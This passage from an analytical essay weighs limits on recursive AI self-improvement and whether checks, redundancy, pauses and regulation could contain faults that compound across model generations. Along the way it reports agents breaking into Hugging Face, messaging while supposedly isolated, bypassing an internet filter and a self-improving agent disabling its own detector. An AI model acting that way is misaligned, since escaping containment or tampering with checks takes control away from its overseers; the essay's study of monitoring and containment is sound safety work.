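Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion predict very fast growth over a very long period without giving evidence strong enough to support that prediction. He does not claim that an explosion is impossible. Fast growth often flattens out. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

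Computer chips are his main example. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014, keeping this up took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. The best chips now have transistors about ten atoms wide and need a great deal of power, and the factories that make them cost billions of dollars. Mines, power stations and factories take time to build, and a delay in any of them could hold up the rest.

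People can remove many of these obstacles. The Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, warned in January 2026 that if AI made research a hundred or a thousand times more productive, the remaining bottlenecks might soon disappear. That would depend on whether more research could remove them. A thousand times as much research could produce a better chip design, but it would barely change how long concrete takes to set.

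Better software can also get more out of the same chips. Thorstad suggests that researchers have worked on algorithms for so long that they may be close to the best possible. The history of Karpathy's chatbot is evidence against this. In 2019, OpenAI needed 5,376 chip-hours (32 chips for 168 hours) to train a model of that quality. Karpathy's first version needed 24 chip-hours (eight chips for three hours). Newer chips account for some of that 224-fold reduction, but Karpathy, and then Autoresearch, would not have found so much to improve if the software had been near its limit in 2019.

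In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. They also use Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, to calculate that ordinary computing could reach about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly three million times today's level of about 10¹³.

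Their software estimate starts from the human brain, which they estimate uses about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. They assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹. If the brain's operations are about as useful as the model's, software as efficient as the brain would need 100,000 times less computing power. They think better algorithms and better teaching could improve on the brain by another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹². The middle of that range gives a total efficiency gain of about 10¹³, or ten trillion times.

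Davidson and colleagues call this a rough research note, and nobody has measured the last factor, which contributes most of the total. Without that factor, software could still become 100,000 times more efficient. A limit that far away would probably not slow self-improvement for some time, although other shortages might.

### Limits on intelligence itself

The most decisive limit would be one that held for every possible mind. Chollet used one candidate, the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over every possible problem. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist and that every intelligence is specialised.

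Yudkowsky replies with coin tosses. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, nobody can predict the next toss. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the right guess for the next one is still 50-50. But in the real world, a coin that has come up heads a thousand times almost certainly has two heads or a heavy bias. A simple rule exploits this by estimating the chance of heads as

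(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives tails a chance of one in six. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than one that always assumes 73% heads. A person is more general still, because she would also notice if the coin alternated between heads and tails. Our world contains patterns, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not stop minds from becoming more general in it.

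Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* collects limits from mathematics and physics. Some problems have a best possible answer. Researchers have worked out perfect play in checkers, for example, so no player can improve on it. Computer scientists have proved that some problems have no general solution. Others probably take so long to solve exactly that any mind would have to settle for approximations, and would need more hardware to improve on them.

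He also reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that limits what a closed loop can learn. Anyone with the first version of a self-improving program and the number 1,000 could run the loop to get the thousandth version, so those two things are enough to describe it. The millionth version would therefore contain only about 20 bits more information than the first, because the number one million takes about 20 bits to write down.

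The proof is less restrictive than it sounds, because it concerns the length of a program's shortest description, not what the program can do. AlphaGo Zero learned from the short rules of Go and games against itself, so a complete recipe for producing it would be fairly short, yet it plays better than any human. The limit also applies only to a system that receives no information from outside, which excludes an AI that reads books or runs experiments.

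Yampolskiy also argues that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as that agent, so it cannot really have improved. This is true in a narrow sense, because a person who can build a calculator could do the same sums by hand, given enough time. But the calculator gives the answer at once, and the engineers who built AlphaGo Zero could not beat it at Go.

Yampolskiy himself says that we are obviously far from any limit set by the matter available for building computers. His list shows that intelligence cannot grow forever and that there are some problems no mind can solve. Apart from the argument about capable agents, very little in it suggests that self-improvement would stop near the human level.

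### How far above people the ceiling might be

A ceiling on self-improvement is reassuring only if it is low. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to the physical limit, and adds that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper limit so recently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor performs billions of steps a second. The skull also limits the size of the brain. Bostrom suggests that humans may be close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since they started one about as soon as they could.

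Yudkowsky argues that self-improvement could have a ceiling and still be dangerous. He calls assuming otherwise the fallacy of "bounded, therefore harmless", and gives the example of an exploding star, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-resistant suit to save anyone.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. But the result depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink.

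| Size of each gain compared with the last | Successive gains | Ceiling, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10%, 5%, 2.5% … | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10%, 9%, 8.1% … | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% … | about 17,000 times |

All three systems have diminishing returns and a ceiling. Nobody knows which row, if any, would describe a self-improving AI, so diminishing returns alone don't show that the ceiling is low. Chalmers adds that a modest gain in intelligence could still have large effects if the system also became much faster.

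Narrow tasks can show how close a ceiling tends to be to human level. In checkers, world champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in over forty years, so a perfect player could do only slightly better. In Go and chess, machines passed the best players by a wide margin. Some kinds of forecasting may be more like checkers, because chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict. Kaj Sotala, whom *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* quotes, concluded in 2017 that the limits to prediction are real but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

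Thorstad reads the record of chess and Go differently, noting that the programs' strength, measured in Elo ratings, rose at a steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially. He takes this from a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found the same pattern in weather forecasting and protein folding. If intelligence behaves like this, an intelligence explosion would need computing power to grow impossibly fast.

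The trend is real, but what it means depends on the scale. Elo ratings are built so that a 400-point lead makes a player's expected score ten times the opponent's, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already noted that almost any measure on which intelligence explodes can be rescaled into one on which it does not. On any scale, steady gains took chess programs from beginner level to well beyond the world champion. Thorstad's evidence is a good reason to doubt that improvement will be sudden, but it gives little reason to think that improvement will end near the level of the top human players.

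### Which sceptical claims have aged badly

Some older objections relied on what AI systems could not yet do. In 2017, Chollet accurately described the AI of the time as extremely specialised, with systems that could only do one task, such as playing Go or classifying pictures. By mid-2026, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's latest models could complete software tasks that would take an engineer more than a working day, and they also answer questions about law and medicine. Chollet's broader claim, that intelligence depends on its surroundings, has held up better, since these models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote.

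Arifette and Dabert wrote that AI systems could fine-tune settings but not rewrite their own code in a truly creative way. The Darwin Gödel Machine has since rewritten its own code, and AlphaEvolve has found better ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in training AI models. It is debatable whether either system is truly creative, but both did more than adjust settings. Arifette and Dabert also wrote that people still choose the goals and supply the computers, which remains true of both systems.

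Arguments from physics and mathematics do not become outdated in this way, because no new model can get around Landauer's limit or improve on perfect play in checkers. The same is true of Chiang's compiler argument and, to a large extent, Thorstad's fish pond argument. Because these arguments do not depend on what AI could do in a particular year, they cannot be used to estimate how close present systems are to a limit.

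Yampolskiy has listed more of these limits than almost anyone, but they do not reassure him. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues against people who dismiss the dangers of AI and warns that even a gradual takeoff lasting ten or twenty years would be short in practical terms.

Chollet predicted that a superhuman AI, like any single person, would be unable to build an AI greater than itself, because only a whole civilisation can do that. The prediction is still untested, and no AI has yet built a better successor without people. But AI companies' models now do a growing share of that work, and they can draw on civilisation's written knowledge to do it.

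## If self-improvement is slow and bounded, can redundancy contain it?

People could contain slow self-improvement if they used the extra time to check each generation and their checks could find the faults that multiply from one generation to the next. A slow pace and a ceiling on improvement don't fix those faults by themselves. Redundant checks can partly make up for a shortage of time if each catches different faults.

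### What checking time buys

In the earlier model of inherited faults, the growth in faults depends on how many generations have passed, not how many months. If each fault leads to 1.2 faults in the next version (m = 1.2), checks have to catch more than a sixth of the faults in each generation to keep the total from growing without limit. A laboratory that spends a year on each generation but checks it for only two weeks does no better per generation than one that builds and checks a new version every two weeks.

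Suppose that a full check takes eight weeks and catches 30% of faults. With a new generation every eight weeks, the number of existing faults is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 each time, so the total stays bounded. If a new generation comes every two weeks and the share caught falls in proportion, to 7.5%, the multiplier becomes 1.2 × 0.925 = 1.11, and faults grow by about 11% a generation. The multiplier is 1 when generations are about four and a half weeks apart.

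The share of faults caught might not fall in proportion to the time spent checking. Testers often find the easy faults first, so two weeks might be enough to catch 20%, which would keep the total bounded. But a two-week check would miss a fault that appears only after a month of use. AI can also speed up the checking. If it made checks four times as fast without making them worse, a two-week gap would be as good as an eight-week one.

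A laboratory gains very little by releasing less often if it keeps rewriting at the same rate. Suppose it releases a version every eight weeks instead of every two, and each version contains as much rewriting as four of the old ones. Each fault then goes through four rounds of multiplication before anyone looks for it. That makes m about 2.07, and catching 30% of the faults still leaves a multiplier of 1.45. To lower the multiplier, the laboratory would have to do less rewriting for each week of checking.

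Adding checkers is another way to raise the catch. The table assumes 10 new faults per generation and checkers whose misses are independent.

| Time between generations | Checkers | Share of faults caught | Faults in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 | 7.5% | grow by about 11% a generation |
| 2 weeks | 2 | 14.4% | grow by about 3% a generation |
| 2 weeks | 3 | 20.9% | settle at about 157 |
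| 8 weeks | 1 | 30% | settle at about 44 |
| 8 weeks | 2 | 51% | settle at about 12 |

Three independent checkers can therefore keep a fast loop bounded where one can't. But if all three find the same faults, they catch 7.5% between them, and the laboratory gets the same result as in the first row. AI models from the same company would probably come closest to finding the same faults.

A ceiling on self-improvement helps if it limits the number of generations. With two-week generations and one checker, a system that starts with no faults has about 155 after 10 generations, 1,180 after a year and 19,000 after two years. If the gains ran out at the tenth generation and the rewriting stopped, the total would stay at 155. But a company might keep rewriting the system after it stopped getting cleverer, to make it cheaper or to fit new chips, and faults could keep accumulating. Even if the rewriting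 stopped, one serious fault among the 155 could cause a disaster.

Nobody has measured m or the catch rate for a real AI laboratory. But the gap between generations may be shrinking. In May 2026, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* reported that people were still in the loop but design cycles were getting shorter.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades, which would leave plenty of time to correct mistakes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into products and from getting people to use those products well. A method can improve suddenly, but the later steps take much longer. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their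 owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what a doctor had already noticed. Self-driving cars improve through a loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, much as AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, improved by playing itself. AlphaZero needed hours, but the cars needed more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads.

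Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement will be a gradual increase in automation, with no single moment when it begins. They think the risks come mainly from deploying AI, so even very fast progress in the laboratory would not be dangerous in itself. They list redundancy among many controls, including audits, monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. They are less keen on having a person approve every action, because either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses business to a competitor with fewer checks.

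This is a strong argument about hospitals and roads, but the self-improvement loop runs inside AI companies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply by a group that forecasts fast AI progress, points out that these companies face little regulation, are very good at using AI, and adopt their own newest models at once. Slow adoption elsewhere gives the public time to find faults in finished products, but it doesn't give a laboratory's staff more time between model generations.

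Recent incidents also make it harder to argue that the risk lies mainly in deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of one another. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, makes a related objection to the argument from history, which is that gradual effects wouldn't imply that AI will behave like earlier technologies.

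Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they write that an attacker does not have to wait for slow adoption. They propose resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They prefer it to limiting who can have powerful AI, because that relies on a single barrier and freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

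The main example is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. People responded with better browsers, faster repairs, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to the internet. When programs appeared that could find flaws far faster than any person, defenders had them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers had.

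Resilience is a better kind of redundancy than several copies of one monitor. A hospital's backups and a laboratory that screens orders for synthetic DNA are unlikely to fail for the same reason. They would also work whether the harm came from a criminal or from an AI that had drifted. But many separate organisations have to pay for them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little so far, and they blame its many veto points and slow procedures. Resilience also can't reduce the number of faults in the AI itself. If those faults kept growing, the defences would have to keep improving too.

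AI Futures Project accepts that controls of this kind suit the early stages, when AI is close to human level, and that they could allow time to develop better methods. It doubts they would contain a system much more capable than its guards. Whether such a system could emerge depends on how high the ceiling on AI capability is. Slow progress gives people time to prepare, but the defences would remain good enough permanently only if the ceiling were low.

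### Drexler's many small services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler suggested that AI could improve itself without any single system doing so. AI development consists of tasks such as proposing designs, preparing data and testing results, and a separate service could do each task with limited time and resources. The services would improve one another, so the process would be recursive, but no service would rewrite itself or pursue goals beyond its current task.

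The main attraction for containment is that people could inspect what passes between services. A fault in the chip-design service might spoil the chips, but it could not directly change how another service marks a test. This would lower m in the fault model. Drexler also argued that developers could keep the services from colluding by training them differently, giving them different information and restricting their communication.

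But Drexler's safeguard depends on variety, and the services might share a common source of faults. If one service prepared the training data for all the rest, a fault in it would spread to the others. The same would happen if a company built every service on one language model, which is much cheaper than training a separate model for each job.

Dividing a system also has a drawback, which Charles Perrow identified in his work on accidents. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise it, decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex. A thousand services can affect one another in many more ways than ten can, and somebody has to understand those effects. People may also be tempted to recombine the services, since one agent that can handle a whole project is more convenient than a set of specialists that each need instructions.

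### The claim that no speed is slow enough

Remmelt Ellen thinks slowing down would only postpone the outcome. He argues that machinery able to maintain and replace all its own parts without people could control its effects on the world only by detecting them, predicting where they lead, comparing them with what its designers wanted, and correcting any difference. Some effects would always escape correction, he says, because the world is far more complicated than any control system.

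Ellen then argues from natural selection that some of the uncorrected effects would happen to help the parts that caused them survive and multiply, so those parts would become more common whether or not anyone intended it. Computer hardware can survive conditions that would kill people, and its manufacture requires such conditions. Silicon, for example, is melted at temperatures above 1,400°C. Over many generations, Ellen argues, the machinery would change the planet in ways that favored its own survival, and people would die out. He cites an estimate by his collaborator Forrest Landry that this would take less than 500 years.

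On this view, more safeguards would not help, because they remove the variants they can detect and the others spread. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because hidden faults behave the same way in the fault model.

In the LessWrong discussion *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a commenter objected that semiconductor factories have failures all the time, but these don't build up until everyone in the factory is dead, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. Ellen, who supports the protest group Stop AI, replied that a factory needs healthy workers and a whole human economy to supply it, so its owners can't let it become too dangerous. Machinery that needed no people wouldn't face that pressure, so only its designed controls would remain. This is a real difference between a factory and a self-sufficient AGI, but it doesn't show that the designed controls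 would fail.

Ellen also holds that people cannot prevent a failure they cannot simulate, and that nobody can simulate how a system will behave after it has learned new code from unknown inputs. Another critic answered that one can reason about a system without simulating it. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program always sorts correctly without testing it on every possible list. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for settling such questions for every possible program, but designers can choose to build programs they are able to analyse.

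This objection defeats the claim that prediction is impossible in principle. It is less useful in practice, because "does not harm people" is harder to define than "returns the list in order". Nobody has proved that a large neural network is harmless, and a system that kept rewriting itself would need a proof that still held after each change.

The same critic proposed dividing an AGI into many agents whose failures were mostly unrelated, so that if one went wrong, the others could restrain it. Ellen doubted that the boundaries between software agents would last. If one agent could take over another, their failures would no longer be unrelated. The agents in the July attack, which exchanged messages while supposedly isolated, are some evidence for his worry. But even imperfect boundaries might reduce the risk, which was the critic's aim.

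Ellen accepts that he has no mathematical proof but says he is preparing a formal model with the researcher Anders Sandberg. Some commenters dismissed the work as crankery. One of them expected the formal result to be sound but to rely on assumptions too strong for it to tell us much about AI.

The step from "some effects escape control" to near-certain extinction is doubtful. The escaping effects would have to multiply, cause fatal harm, and continue to do so after people or machines had seen the damage. People would also have to lose the power to choose which versions of the AI survive. While a laboratory still makes that choice, it can select for safety as well as ability, and the argument doesn't yet apply. The argument is still a reason to keep that power, even if progress is slow.

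### How safety practice slackens

Slow self-improvement gives an organisation more time to check its systems, but also more time to become careless. Shrivastava and colleagues based their account of how procedures slacken partly on the work of Scott Snook, who called the process practical drift. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that staff depart from procedure to work more efficiently, and that a good safety record makes them complacent about doing so.

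Snook developed the idea from an accident over northern Iraq in 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. Written orders required fighters to search the area before any other aircraft entered. In practice, helicopter crews often went in first, and they used a different radio frequency from the fighters. These habits had caused no trouble on earlier flights, and each group thought its own way of working was normal.

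An AI laboratory could drift in the same way. Suppose its checks at first catch 30% of faults in each eight-week generation, and that share then falls by one percentage point a generation as reviewers trust the system more. The total number of faults, which had settled at 44, reaches only about 52 after five generations. After 14 generations, a little over two years, the checks catch less than the one sixth needed to keep faults bounded, and the total has more than doubled without anyone making a decision that looked reckless.

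Fast progress can erode checks too, because reviewers have less time, but when progress is slow, reviewers may feel safe. Each added reviewer also gives the others another reason to relax, as in Sagan's example of shirking. A laboratory could resist this drift by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find. This would reveal a falling catch rate before anything went wrong, which a good safety record would not.

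### Remedies other than more copies

Simplifying the system reduces the number of faults that need catching. If a simpler design lowered m from 1.2 to 1, even the hurried two-week check, which catches 7.5% of faults, would keep their number bounded at about 123 instead of letting it grow without limit. Simplicity is hard to achieve in a language model's weights, but more realistic in its scaffold and in the programs that monitor it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention using simpler, more reliable systems to oversee more capable ones.

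Looser coupling limits the damage from each fault. Besides restricting an agent's access, a laboratory can make actions reversible and delay the effects of changes. After automated trading contributed to a sudden market crash in 2010, American regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading so that people can find out what is happening. These measures work even against faults nobody has thought of. They also slow work down, and a company competing on speed may gradually remove them.

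Returning to an earlier version can remove a fault that nobody understands. Developers can keep the old weights and code, and run new tests on them to find out when a problem began. The later they notice the fault, the more work they lose by going back. If checks have a 5% chance of finding a particular fault in each generation, they take 20 generations on average to find it, and developers must then give up everything built since it appeared. The old version must also be clean, which Ken Thompson showed with his compiler is hard to establish from the source code. Restoring an old version also can't undo a leak of private data or an attack on another company.

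Developers can protect the correction rate itself by using tests that the system cannot alter. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent could not have disabled its detector if the markers had been out of its reach. Keeping the tests on separate computers under human control is a fairly cheap precaution. But a system can still learn to pass a fixed test it cannot change, because the laboratory keeps whichever versions score well. Developers therefore need to hold back some tests and use them rarely, because a test becomes less useful each time they use it to reject a version and try again.

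Outside evaluators can find mistakes that everyone in a company shares. METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey are a small example. Outsiders also have less reason to approve a version in time for a launch. But they can examine only what the company shows them, and those brought in just before a release may see only the finished model and not the generations that led to it. They would be more useful if they could examine each generation before it helped to build the next.

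All of these remedies except simplicity work only if someone is willing to wait. A circuit breaker has to stay open, an outside evaluator needs time, and returning to an old version loses months of progress. The most direct remedy is to pause after each generation until the checks are finished.

### Whether developers will stop

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they could pause at least some of their work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training for its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

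OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company ended that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

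These decisions were expensive for companies in close competition, so they are good evidence against the idea that no developer would ever stop. But both companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself what to pause. A fault that builds up unnoticed would not prompt such a pause, and even an obvious fault can take time to trace. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If a new generation arrived every two weeks, that delay would have used up more than half of the time for checking.

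Occasional pauses would also do too little in the fault model. Suppose a laboratory builds a generation every two weeks and sometimes stops for a full eight-week check. One hurried generation followed by a full check multiplies the faults by 1.11 × 0.84, or about 0.93, so they stay bounded. With two hurried generations before the check, the multiplier is about 1.03, so the faults grow. On these numbers, the laboratory would have to run a full check at least every second generation, whether or not anything seemed wrong. Neither company has adopted such a schedule. In February, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

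A careful company may also fear that others will carry on. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* relays an objection from the writer Scott Alexander that pressure to slow down would mostly affect the most careful companies, and those in the United States, so more reckless developers might build advanced AI first. Investors are willing to pay for speed. In May 2026, The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI that improves* reported that Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to build AI that improves itself in an accelerating loop, had raised that sum with fewer than 30 employees and no product.

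Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners are common in industry and that governments have often ended them. American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants were all dangerous until regulation made their owners bear more of the cost of accidents. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been careful and has done best. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence to operate, and fell behind.

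A regulator could revoke Cruise's licence because a car crash happens in public, but it has to rely on a company's own reports to learn about drift inside a laboratory. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how uncertain such reporting is even in the European Union, which has a law on the subject. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of shared code. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about which incidents a company has to report.
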